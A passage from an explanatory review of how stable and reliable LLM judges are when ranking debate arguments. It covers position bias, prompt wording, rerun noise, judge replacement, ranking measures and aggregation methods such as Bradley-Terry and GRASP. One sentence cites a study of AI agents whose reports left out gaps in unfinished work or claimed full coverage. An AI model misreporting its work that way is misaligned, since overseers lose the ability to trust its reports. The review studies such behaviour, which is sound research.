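Under the plain prompt, the correlation varied with argument length. It was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 in the third quarter and 0.24 among the longest. With reasoning and three examples, it stayed between 0.63 and 0.69 across lengths.

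The paper calls these differences positional and length bias, but they show where the rankings were accurate, not whether the judges placed early or short arguments too high. The figures are also sensitive to small changes in ranking, because a quarter of a 13-argument debate holds only three or four arguments. With three arguments and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

### When the order carries meaning

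To test how much the models relied on chronological order, the researchers shuffled the arguments in the debates into five random orders that preserved the direction of the links between them. They ran this test only on Llama 3 70B. On DebatePedia, the model's correlation with QuAD fell from 0.04 to −0.14 under the plain prompt and from 0.45 to 0.34 with reasoning and three examples. On the play, the correlation barely changed under the plain prompt (0.09 and 0.11) but fell from 0.35 to 0.17 with reasoning and three examples.

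Part of this drop comes from lost context rather than position bias. In a conversation, a reply usually comes soon after the claim it answers, and phrases such as "that figure" make sense only in context. Shuffling removes this information, so a careful human reader would probably do worse too. Still, the result shows that the model relied on the order of the conversation to work out which arguments attacked which.

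Speaking order also gives some debaters a real advantage, which a judge can easily overrate. *Debatrix* (2024) tested GPT-4 on competition debates between four teams. GPT-4 always chose one of the two teams in the closing half, usually the one that spoke last. The paper's likely explanation is that the last speaker can refute everyone else without being refuted. People can err by favoring the first speaker instead. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, human judges chose the right culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

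A user who ranks debate speeches could keep the transcript in order and list the labels to be ranked separately below it. Shuffling only that list leaves the conversation intact, so any change in the ranking beyond the normal variation between identical runs is an unintended shift. This test would miss a bias towards late speakers, because they would still come last in the transcript.

### Reasons before or after the ranking

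A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. If the answer gives the ranking first and the reasons after it, the written reasons can't have influenced the ranking, though they may be sensible and may even describe what determined it. A user who asks for a ranking "with a brief explanation" often gets an answer in this order.

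Reasons written before the ranking can influence it, but may not. Writing them first matters less for models that reason before their visible answer, because these models can work through the arguments and choose an order before returning a bare list.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* comes closest to a controlled comparison on arguments. With three worked examples in both cases, adding reasoning raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.46 on DebatePedia and from 0.24 to 0.35 on the play. But the reasoning prompts used three separate requests to have the models comment on each argument, write out the attacks and supports, and then rank the arguments. The models also identified the attacks and supports better with examples, so the gain may come from mapping the debate first. The gain could be much smaller for a prompt about a different quality, such as persuasiveness.

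Reasoning before the verdict can also slightly reduce accuracy. When the prompt assigned no role, four of the five small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested were less accurate with reasoning than with a one-word verdict, perhaps because the answer key left them little to work out.

Early reasoning models had no clear advantage over ordinary ones. DeepSeek R1 matched the best of the four ordinary models on *Twelve Angry Men* but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, and it often broke the required output format. In the pair tests by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini was as consistent as GPT-4o on chat answers (76%) and slightly more consistent on software tasks (84% against 80%). Newer models reason much better, but the largest recent study doesn't show whether this makes them better judges, because Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could. No study has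 yet compared how one current judge ranks the same arguments with reasoning off, with reasons given before the ranking, and with reasons given after it, though this would be cheap to run.

### How the judge must write its answer

The format of the answer can make the task harder or easier. In *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (2024), de Wynter and Yuan had GPT-4 find the arguments in reviews of scientific papers. They kept the task description the same and changed only the format of the input and the answer. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 64.5% when it had to copy out the sentences and 70.6% when the lines were numbered and it could return the numbers. In a second task, it matched each reviewer's argument to the reply by the paper's authors. It scored 53.8% when it copied out sentences, but 9.9%, which is worse than guessing, when it filled in a table of zeros and ones.

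Step-by-step reasoning made the results steadier. When the model reasoned this way, de Wynter and Yuan found no significant difference between answers given as line numbers and answers given as tags. They take this as a sign that the outputs were alike, although the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. For ranking prompts, the study suggests showing a short label beside each argument and asking the judge to answer with those labels. A grid showing which argument beats which would hold more information, but the judge might fill it in incorrectly.

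Scoring the arguments one at a time avoids the need for a complete list, but the order of the scale also affects the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied how a five-point scale appeared in the prompt. The table shows the share of scores that changed on a benchmark of 2,780 written answers.

| Judge | Levels listed from 5 to 1 | Letters for scores | Roman numerals | Model answer marked 5 added |
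|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, since the study doesn't report how often scores changed when the prompt stayed the same. Most were also small. When reversing the levels changed GPT-4o's score, the average change was 1.2 points, and the model's correlation with human scores hardly changed (0.567 before, 0.584 after). Li and colleagues advise against listing the levels in random order because it tends to make judges less accurate, but GPT-4o's correlation on this benchmark rose to 0.595 with random order.

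The model answer had the largest effect, and judges generally agreed best with people when it had full marks. When it was marked 1 to 4, several judges gave scores closer to that mark. Model answers are difficult to use for debates, where there is rarely one ideal argument. A model answer about economics might lead the judge to mark down good moral arguments.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated the levels of a rubric as the options of a multiple-choice question. They rotated the levels, forwards and backwards, so that every score appeared in every position equally often. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B picked all positions almost equally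 often.

This bias can change the ranking because it doesn't move all scores equally. When the judges scored four answers to the same question, changing the order of the levels changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of questions. The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge scores several criteria at once. In Padolsey's tests, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last.

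Letters can also have a meaning of their own. Padolsey had models rate how sexist a text was. The average rating was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 but 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant most sexist. School grades may explain the gap, because "A" normally means good and "5" often does too. A debate rubric that gives high scores for a bad quality, such as reliance on fallacies, could cause the same confusion.

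### Malformed rankings

A judge told to return every label exactly once sometimes fails to do so, and it can also invent labels. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) lists omitted items, repeated items and refusals as the usual failures when models rank search results. *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for such rankings, counts missing items, repetitions and wrong formats separately.

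Judges give invalid answers more often when they rank long lists. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B ranked images of people. Fewer than 1% of its answers were invalid for lists of fewer than 16 images, but the rate rose steeply for longer lists, and in the worst settings up to a third of requests needed a correction. After correction, at most 2.6% were still invalid. Any example of the answer format has to show the labels in some order, which the judge might imitate, so the study's prompt used the same arbitrary order every time.

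Counting the labels isn't enough to catch these errors. For the five arguments in the monopoly debate, the answer B, A, C, E, E has the right length, but D is missing. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) checked rankings of 140 items for length, the number of different labels, nonexistent labels, and missing labels, and excluded every ranking that failed. A model's own check can be wrong. In *Card Sorting Simulator* (2025), models that sorted cards into groups sometimes stated that they had included every card exactly once when they had not.

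Some formatting errors are harmless. *SortBench* (2025) needed fifteen custom programs to read sorted lists with missing brackets or with explanations added at the end. The order in such an answer may still be usable, and discarding it would penalize the judge for its formatting.

Silent repairs are more dangerous. When a document was still missing after three attempts, the software in *Likert or Not* (2025) ranked it last in its batch. In a debate, that would look like a harsh verdict. If the judge would have placed the missing argument 5th of twenty, moving it to last reverses 15 pairs and lowers τ to 0.84. Other systems fall back on the order in which the items arrived. If two judges both failed on the same debate, their repaired rankings would be identical, and the failures would count as perfect agreement (τ = 1).

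Judges tend to give invalid answers on the hard cases, so dropping those answers leaves an easier set. On the factual questions used by Labruna and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave at most 22 invalid answers out of 7,609 when it had the supporting passage. Without the passage, it gave 507 in one order and 2,026 in the other. A stability figure based only on the valid answers would leave out many of the questions on which the judge was least certain, so reports should give the number of invalid answers beside it.

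## Measuring whether a ranking is stable

A ranking can be stable across reruns of the same prompt, paraphrases of the prompt, reorderings of the list of arguments, or different judges. A judge can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a judge that always returned the arguments in the order it received them would give the same ranking across reruns and paraphrases, and it would agree perfectly with a second judge that did the same. But shuffling the list would change its ranking.

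Real judges show milder versions of this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on chat answers between identical runs. Yet in *BayesJudge*, the same model strongly favoured whichever summary appeared second.

Rerun noise limits the other three because any comparison between two single rankings includes it. A judge that often disagrees with itself on an identical prompt will, on average, disagree at least as much across paraphrases, so it makes sense to measure reruns first.

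### A test procedure

The user keeps the same judge, settings and debates throughout, words one question as several prompts, and has someone else check that the prompts mean the same thing. Next, they draw a few random orders for each list of arguments and use the same orders with every prompt. They run each combination of prompt and order more than once, with response caching off, because a cache would return the stored answer instead of running the judge again.

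Five prompts, four orders and three runs give 60 rankings of each debate, which form 1,770 pairs of rankings. The user groups these pairs by what differs between the two rankings and averages the swap distance within each group. With made-up results, the summary might look like this:

| What differs | Pairs of rankings per debate | Mean swap distance | Mean τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 60 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
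| Order of the list | 270 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Wording of the prompt | 360 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Order and wording | 1,080 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Rerunning the prompt reverses the order of 5% of argument pairs and rewording it reverses 20%, so rewording accounts for about 15 percentage points. In a debate with twenty arguments, those 15 points are 28 or 29 of the 190 pairs. Shuffling the list accounts for another 7 points, or about 13 pairs.

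Like the measure that Bellibatlu and colleagues use, the extra distance beyond reruns can understate how much rewording affects a hesitant judge.

A mean distance of 0.20 might come from debates that are all near 0.20, or from many stable debates and a few in which the order is almost random. A user should therefore look at the figures for individual debates before deciding what to do about the prompt.

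### Confidence intervals and proof of stability

Thirty debates with twenty arguments each contain 5,700 pairs, but the pairs within a debate are not independent, because moving one argument from last place to first reverses 19 of them at once. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole debates. Each resample consists of 30 debates drawn at random from the original 30, allowing repeats. The extra distance is recalculated for each of several thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

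If the extra distance varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval around 0.15 runs from about 0.11 to 0.19. With only ten debates, it would run from 0.09 to 0.21. Debates on the same motion tend to give similar results. StructDebate has six debates on each of its 50 motions, so anyone using it should draw whole motions, each with all six of its debates.

Adding debates probably does more to settle a ranking than rerunning the judge on the same ones. Ayyagari used a similar method on rankings of ten language models to test which neighbouring models the data could separate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the data could not separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs on one benchmark, and the same number would have remained unresolved without any rerun noise. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited set of questions the models had answered.

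A test that finds no shift doesn't prove that a ranking is stable, because a small test can miss a large shift. *Judging a Review by its Cover* addresses this problem in a study of 29 LLM-based measures of peer review quality. The study kept the prompt fixed and used 4,044 rewrites of 674 reviews that changed the wording but kept the content. Scores shifted detectably for 23 measures. Only seven passed an equivalence test, which checked whether the average shift was reliably smaller than a set limit. One of those seven also had a detectable shift, but it was tiny.

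The same approach suits rankings, with two changes. The first is to look at how individual scores change instead of the average shift. The average matters little for a ranking, because the order can change completely without moving it, and an equal rise in every score moves it without changing the order. For example, one measure that passed counts the insights in a review. Rewriting lowered the count by only 0.36 on average, but the changes for individual reviews had a standard deviation of 5.3, which could easily reorder them. The second change is to set limits that don't depend on how much the changes vary. The study set each limit at a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes, which allows noisier measures a larger average shift.

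For a ranking prompt, a fixed limit on swap distance avoids both problems. A user might accept a distance of up to 0.05 beyond rerun noise, which is about ten of 190 pairs. With an estimate of 0.02, the ranking meets the limit if the interval ends at 0.04, but the test was too small to tell if the interval ends at 0.10.

### Rerun noise at temperature 0

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the answers should be identical. The usual explanation is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests they process at the same time, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Ayyagari takes this explanation from earlier work and doesn't test it, but does measure how often the answers change. Four judges compared answers by ten language models with a reference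 answer, repeating each comparison ten times. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts on each of two benchmarks.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The noise is concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdict varied across ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons. Within that group, two runs picked at random disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the platform could have returned some stored answers.

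Yagubyan found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Yagubyan counts the runs that differ from the majority, while Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree. Nine verdicts for A and one for B give a flip rate of 10% by Yagubyan's method and 20% (9 of 45 pairs) by Ayyagari's. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the flips that remain at temperature 0 may come from position bias.

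Recent judges can be fairly consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 reports by AI agents that had left work incomplete and judged whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. Over eight repeats, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the reports. For 43 of the other 69, its verdicts varied between leaving the gap out and claiming full coverage, which are hard to tell apart when a report is vague.

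Noise of this size can matter when the items' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini repeat its scoring ten times. The resulting uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models in adjacent ranks.

For twenty arguments, a flip rate of 5% corresponds to nine or ten reversed pairs and a τ of about 0.90. These figures are only a rough guide to holistic ranking, where the judge writes out the whole list. Each label then depends on the ones before it, so one early change can affect all the later ones.

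### When the judge is replaced

Sometimes a user has to change judges because a company has withdrawn the old one. Ayyagari had planned to test an older version of Gemini Pro, but it disappeared from the platform during the study.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested two ways of upgrading a judge. One was to use larger Qwen3 models, in steps from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was to use later versions of MiniMax's M2 model, up to M2.7. Of the 18 one-step upgrades across three datasets of paired answers, only two reliably changed accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size. On one dataset, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

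A different model led on each of the three datasets. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). The most recent MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped positions.

Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts, so the MiniMax result doesn't show that one version can safely replace another. Suppose an old and a new judge each get 80 of 100 pairs right. They may be wrong about the same 20 pairs or about entirely different ones, so anywhere from 0 to 40 verdicts may have changed. The test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of verdicts an upgrade corrects with the number it spoils, so it shows no difference whether both numbers are 20 or both are 0.

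Ayyagari compared different judges' rankings of ten language models on Arena-Hard. The rankings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, had a τ of 0.78. Rankings from repeated runs of the same judge had an average τ of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, so the upgrade changed the order more than a rerun did. The rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 agreed much less, with a τ of 0.42.

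Agreement between two judges also depends on what they are judging. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 had a τ of 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2 but 0.64 on Arena-Hard. Part of this gap may come from a length limit that cut off some Arena-Hard answers, because the judges may have penalised the incomplete answers differently.

A single judge can make a result look more robust than it is. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings of the language models, such as a newer version beating an older one. With Gemini as judge, 12 held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge. In one of the disputed cases, Gemini was the only judge to rank its own answers above those of a large Qwen model. Gemini may be biased towards its own writing, or the cut-off answers may explain the result. The same risk arises when a judge ranks arguments by a model from its own family.

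A user who expects to change judges can keep a set of reference debates and the old judge's rankings of them from several runs. The new judge can then rank the same debates with the same prompts and orders. If the two judges' rankings differ only slightly more than each judge's own rankings differ between runs, the replacement is fairly safe for debates of that kind.

### Finding which part of the prompt matters

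Comparing two long prompts shows that something in them changes the order, but a factorial test can show which part. Take four parts of the logic-engine and adjudicator prompts, each in two versions:

- the role line: absent, or "rigorous logic engine"
- the criteria: only the word "strongest", or logic, impact and relevance
- the fallacy rule: absent or present
- the tie-break in favour of detail: absent or present

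All combinations make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts. For each part, eight pairs of prompts differ in that part and nothing else. The average swap distance over those eight pairs, minus the rerun distance, measures how far the part moves the order. Running every prompt twice on 30 debates takes 960 requests per judge. Made-up results might be:

| Part changed | Mean swap distance | Beyond a rerun distance of 0.05 |
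|---|---|---|
| Role line | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Criteria | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Fallacy rule | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Tie-break | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Here the role line hardly affects the ranking, and the criteria affect it most. Naming logic, impact and relevance makes the question more specific than "strongest" does, so the shift is not a fault in the criteria, and much of it may be intended.

Testing one bare prompt and four versions with a single addition each would require fewer runs, but it would miss interactions between the additions. For example, the fallacy rule might reverse 15% of pairs when the prompt only asks for the "strongest" arguments, but 7% when the criteria already include logic. The full design can detect this difference because it compares prompts with and without the fallacy rule four times under each condition.

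However, the swap distances of two edits can't be added to get their combined effect. Two edits that each reverse 10% of pairs may together reverse 20%, or none if the second undoes the first. Swap distance also doesn't show which arguments moved up or down. To find out whether the tie-break favours long arguments, the user has to compare the average rank of long arguments with and without it.

Running the same 16 prompts with several judges could show which edit lowered the agreement, a question the experiment by Misra and colleagues left open. The user would calculate the average τ between judges for each prompt, then compare the results for the eight prompts that include the fallacy rule with those for the eight that don't, and repeat the comparison for each of the other parts.

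### Choosing a measure

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ both cover the whole list. The formula for ρ uses the difference d between an argument's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Top-k overlap covers only the first k places and ignores the order within them.

Rank-biased overlap, a measure from research on search engines, is a compromise. It calculates the shared fraction of the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, and gives each depth less weight than the one before. If A_d is the shared fraction of the top d, then

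RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

where p is the chance that a reader who has read one argument goes on to the next. At p = 0.8, the average reader reads five. Beyond the end of a complete list, A_d stays at 1.

The table shows how the four measures respond to changes in a ranking of twenty arguments.

| Change | τ | ρ | Top-3 overlap | RBO (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd trade places | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
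| 19th and 20th trade places | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last argument moves to first | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top three trade places with the next three | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Top three stay, the rest reverse | −0.43 | −0.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Random order (average) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The choice of measure should depend on how people will use the ranking. Judged by τ alone, the fourth row would look very stable and the fifth very unstable. But on a website showing the top three arguments, the change in the fourth row would replace all three, while the change in the fifth would have no effect.

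The last row matters because even random rankings overlap on average. Two of them are expected to share k/n of their top k, which is 3/20 = 0.15 for the top three of twenty and 0.075 for the top three of forty. For rank-biased overlap, the chance level is (1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p)).

Ignoring the overlap expected by chance can reverse a comparison. Under the original prompt of Misra and colleagues, the top-three overlap was 0.385 for forty arguments and 0.410 for twenty, so the judges seem to agree more on the shorter lists. If overlap means the fraction of the top three that is shared, subtracting the overlap expected by chance and dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance gives 0.34 for forty arguments and 0.31 for twenty.

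The effect was stronger when the judges' rankings were compared within a single angle. For social arguments, the top-five overlap under the original prompt was 0.98, even though the judges put 31% of the pairs in opposite orders. A debate has three to seven arguments per angle on average, so a top five includes all or most of them however the judge ranks them.

Flip rate is the natural measure for pairwise verdicts. If ties aren't allowed, two judges that answer at random disagree half the time, so a flip rate of 50% means the verdicts contain no repeatable information. For complete rankings without ties, the share of flipped pairs is the swap distance.

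The measures can also move in opposite directions. The structural-sufficiency prompt raised τ in the pools but lowered the top-three overlap, so a report should give at least one measure for the whole list and one for the top.

Misra and colleagues list 3,597 swaps for one judge under this prompt, but 780 pairs allow at most 780 swaps. They got nearly the same figure (3,574) with a second way of calculating the consensus, so the choice of consensus method isn't the cause. A list needs at least 86 labels to contain 3,597 pairs, so some answers may have repeated labels many times. Ayyagari saw something similar in an early trial at temperature 0, where about 24% of Gemini's answers were unreadable, apparently because the model got stuck repeating itself. Repeated labels are a guess, and Misra and colleagues discuss the number as a real divergence. Without the raw answers, it shouldn't count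 as a measure of disagreement.

### Stability is not validity

A ranking can be stable without reflecting the quality of the arguments. A judge that sorted arguments alphabetically by their first word would score a τ of 1 across reruns, paraphrased prompts and shuffled lists, and against any other judge that sorted the same way.

Real judges can also be repeatable for bad reasons. Besides Qwen 3 8B, Norman and colleagues found one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agreed with itself almost perfectly on reruns (0.988) but had a strong position bias. The share of its verdicts favoring the first answer was 12.5 percentage points from 50%. If there were no ties, the order of the answers must have decided at least a quarter of the pairs. They recommend running every comparison at least three times, testing each pair in both orders, and using two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one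 on correct answers. They also advise checking specifically for position bias whenever agreement on reruns exceeds 0.95.

They also recommend correcting agreement with people for chance, using Cohen's κ, a version of κ for two raters. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's verdicts on 84.9% of one benchmark but had a κ of only 0.511. Chance alone can't explain this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three equally common verdicts (A, B and tie), 84.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. The 84.9% leaves out the pairs that people called ties, and κ apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the gap. A report should therefore state how ties are counted in each figure.

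A stability test also needs edits that should change the ranking, to catch judges like the alphabetical one. One such edit changes the criterion from logic to rhetoric, which reverses roughly 20% to 30% of pairs in human rankings. Another deletes an argument's reason and leaves only the claim. The edited argument should then rank lower. If it keeps its place in most debates, the judge is probably responding to something other than the reasoning.

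Suppose two judges both change their verdicts on 2% of pairs, beyond rerun noise, when the user paraphrases the prompt. When the user replaces "logically" with "rhetorically", the first changes its verdict on 25% of pairs and the second on 3%. The judges would look equally good if the user tested only paraphrases, but only the first responds to a change in the question.

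## Methods that make rankings steadier

Besides rewording the request, a user can try several methods to steady a judge's ranking. In most of the methods researchers have tested, the judge answers many small questions and a formula combines the answers. Others fix the rubric in advance, use software to search for a better prompt, or average several rankings.

### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

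The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking by giving every argument a strength, v. The probability that argument i beats argument j is

P(i beats j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

An argument with a strength of 4 should beat one with a strength of 2 in two thirds of comparisons, and one with a strength of 1 in four fifths of them.

Suppose a judge compares each pair of arguments A, B and E from the monopoly debate 15 times, using several wordings and both orders. A beats B 10 times, B beats E 10 times and A beats E 12 times. Software finds the strengths by starting from a guess and repeatedly replacing each one with

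vᵢ = wins of i / Σ [nᵢⱼ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. Here the strengths settle at 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for E. For example, A has 22 wins, and 22 / (15/6 + 15/5) is 4 again. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

The model doesn't need a verdict on every pair. If the judge had never compared A with E, the other verdicts would still make A four times as strong as E. The model also handles cycles. If A beats B, B beats E and E beats A once each, all three get the same strength. But because each argument has only one strength, the model can't represent an argument that does well against one particular opponent, as a rebuttal might.

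Ocampo and colleagues used the model to rank the 1,271 arguments that Gienapp and colleagues collected, with 12 open-weight language models as judges. The 13,952 comparisons cover only about a third of the possible pairs, but each argument appears in about 22 of them, so some of a judge's errors cancel out.

The experiment used three styles of prompt. The zero-shot prompt only asks which argument is stronger. The few-shot prompt adds three examples from the same topic: a clear win for A, a clear win for B and a tie. The chain-of-thought prompt lists detailed criteria and tells the judge to think step by step. But the judge may only answer "A", "B" or "Tie", so it can't write out its reasoning, and this prompt mainly tests the effect of the criteria.

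The table shows results for six of the judges, averaged over logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The first three columns give τ with the human ranking, and the last three give the share of pairs that received the same verdict in all three runs.

| Judge | τ, plain | τ, examples | τ, criteria | Same verdict, plain | Same verdict, examples | Same verdict, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
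| Llama-70B | 0.301 | 0.327 | 0.320 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.319 | 0.314 | 0.302 | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Command-R-104B | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.242 | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Olmo2-32B | 0.257 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-8B | 0.176 | 0.104 | 0.037 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-22B | −0.063 | −0.035 | −0.056 | 49% | 35% | 38% |

No style was best for every judge. Examples made the three largest judges more consistent, but brought two of them only slightly closer to the human ranking and lowered τ for Olmo2-32B and Llama-8B. Llama-8B showed almost no correlation when given the detailed criteria.

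Mistral-22B with examples gave the same verdict in every run for only 35% of pairs. Ocampo and colleagues still describe the verdicts in their study as stable, because at most 7.75% of them differed across runs. That maximum comes from the same model and setup, and it includes only the pairs that received all three possible answers.

Some of the perfect scores are also suspicious. The judges ran at temperature 1, where random sampling should produce at least a few changes among 13,952 verdicts, yet Llama-8B never changed one. When given examples, Olmo2-32B changed no verdicts on two qualities and about 7,900 on the third. Some runs may have reused the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices, in which case they weren't independent tests.

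Llama-70B with examples agreed best with human verdicts, with a κ of 0.493. On the same measure, random answers scored 0.286 and always answering "A" scored between 0.41 and 0.44. The usual κ would be about 0 for both, so 0.493 indicates weaker agreement here than it normally would. The rankings are better evidence that the model's verdicts reflected quality. Llama-70B's ranking had a Pearson correlation of 0.473 with the human ranking and a Spearman's ρ of 0.477. Its τ was 0.327, compared with 0.081 for always answering "A".

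Comparisons between judges are more relevant to stability. Llama-70B's rankings with the plain prompt and with three added examples had a τ of 0.718, so the examples reversed about 14% of pairs. Its ranking with examples had a τ of 0.632 with Qwen2.5-72B's ranking under the plain prompt, but 0.423 with Command-R-104B's and 0.344 with Llama-8B's. Under the original holistic prompt, the judges that Misra and colleagues tested had an average τ of at most 0.337. Pairwise comparison may well be steadier, but the arguments compared in pairs also varied more in quality, which makes agreement easier.

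How ties are counted can also change the ranking when some arguments have more ties than others. Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as two comparisons, with one win for each side, so a tie has twice the weight of a clear verdict. If A beats B once and ties with it once, A has two wins to B's one and is rated twice as strong. Counting the tie as half a win for each side would make A three times as strong.

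Estimating arguments' strengths from the verdicts can't correct position bias in those verdicts. Mistral-22B chose whichever argument was labelled "B" about 90% of the time, so the strengths estimated from its verdicts mostly reflect how often each argument had that label. Comparing every pair in both orders would largely solve this, because a judge that chose only by position would then give each argument in the pair one win.

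### Scoring attacks instead of arguments

GRASP, the method Misra and colleagues propose, never asks which argument is stronger. The judge sees two arguments and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the first attacks or undermines the second. It does this for every pair in both directions. A fixed rule then calculates each argument's strength s from the scores:

new sⱼ = (1 − γ)sⱼ + γ × (1 + β Σ Dₖⱼsₖ) / (1 + α Σ Wᵢⱼsᵢ)

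Wᵢⱼ is the strength of i's attack on j. Dₖⱼ measures how much k defends j by attacking j's attackers, and it comes from multiplying the scores along each two-step path. Stronger attackers lower s more, and stronger defenders raise it more. α and β set the weights of attack and defence, and γ sets how far each s moves per round. Every s starts at 1, and the rule repeats until the values stop changing.

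Suppose c attacks b and b attacks a, both at full strength, with α = 1 and β = 0.6. Nothing attacks or defends c, so it stays at 1. b has one attacker and no defender, so it falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The attack on a now comes from a weakened b, and c defends a:

a = (1 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 1 × 0.5) = 1.07

The final order is a, c, b. Putting a above b makes sense because c counters b's attack. But a also ranks above c, which is unattacked, and this conflicts with the paper's condition that unattacked arguments should not rank below attacked ones. In this chain, a ranks above c whenever β is above 0.5, and the main experiments used 0.6.

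GRASP broke only 0.3% of the paper's ranking conditions in tests on artificial debates, so those tests presumably used a lower β or didn't apply this condition to chains. Setting β to 0.25 avoids the problem, because a then ends at 0.83, below c. In another test, Misra and colleagues found practically the same agreement between judges at that setting.

Agreement between the six judges was much higher with GRASP than with holistic ranking:

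| Measure | Pools, holistic | Pools, GRASP | Multi-turn, holistic | Multi-turn, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.337 | 0.623 | 0.309 | 0.626 |
| Swap distance | 0.331 | 0.189 | 0.345 | 0.187 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.425 | 0.780 | 0.380 | 0.779 |
| Top-three overlap | 0.385 | 0.509 | 0.410 | 0.487 |

With GRASP, two judges ranking twenty arguments disagreed on about 36 pairs instead of 66. Five judges ranked the argument for search warrants first and the sixth ranked it second, whereas their holistic ranks for it had ranged from 5th to 20th. Agreement improved less at the top of the list, where two judges still shared only about half of their top three.

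Part of the gain probably comes from averaging. In a debate with 20 arguments, 19 attack scores count against each one, so a few odd scores have little effect. The judges also agreed fairly well on the attacks themselves, with correlations between two judges' scores mostly between 0.55 and 0.95.

Misra and colleagues checked the scores on 152 pairs of points and counterpoints that people wrote for a debate website. On average, judges gave the counterpoint an attack score of 0.756 and other arguments on the same page 0.382. The intended counterpoint was among the five strongest attackers for 67% of points. The judges can recognise many real attacks, although they often score another argument higher.

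The main drawback is the number of requests. Scoring n arguments takes n(n − 1) requests, or 380 for twenty arguments and 1,560 for forty, while holistic ranking takes one.

### Does GRASP answer the same question?

An obvious objection is that GRASP measures structural sufficiency, not general strength, so users get a steadier ranking partly by asking a different question.

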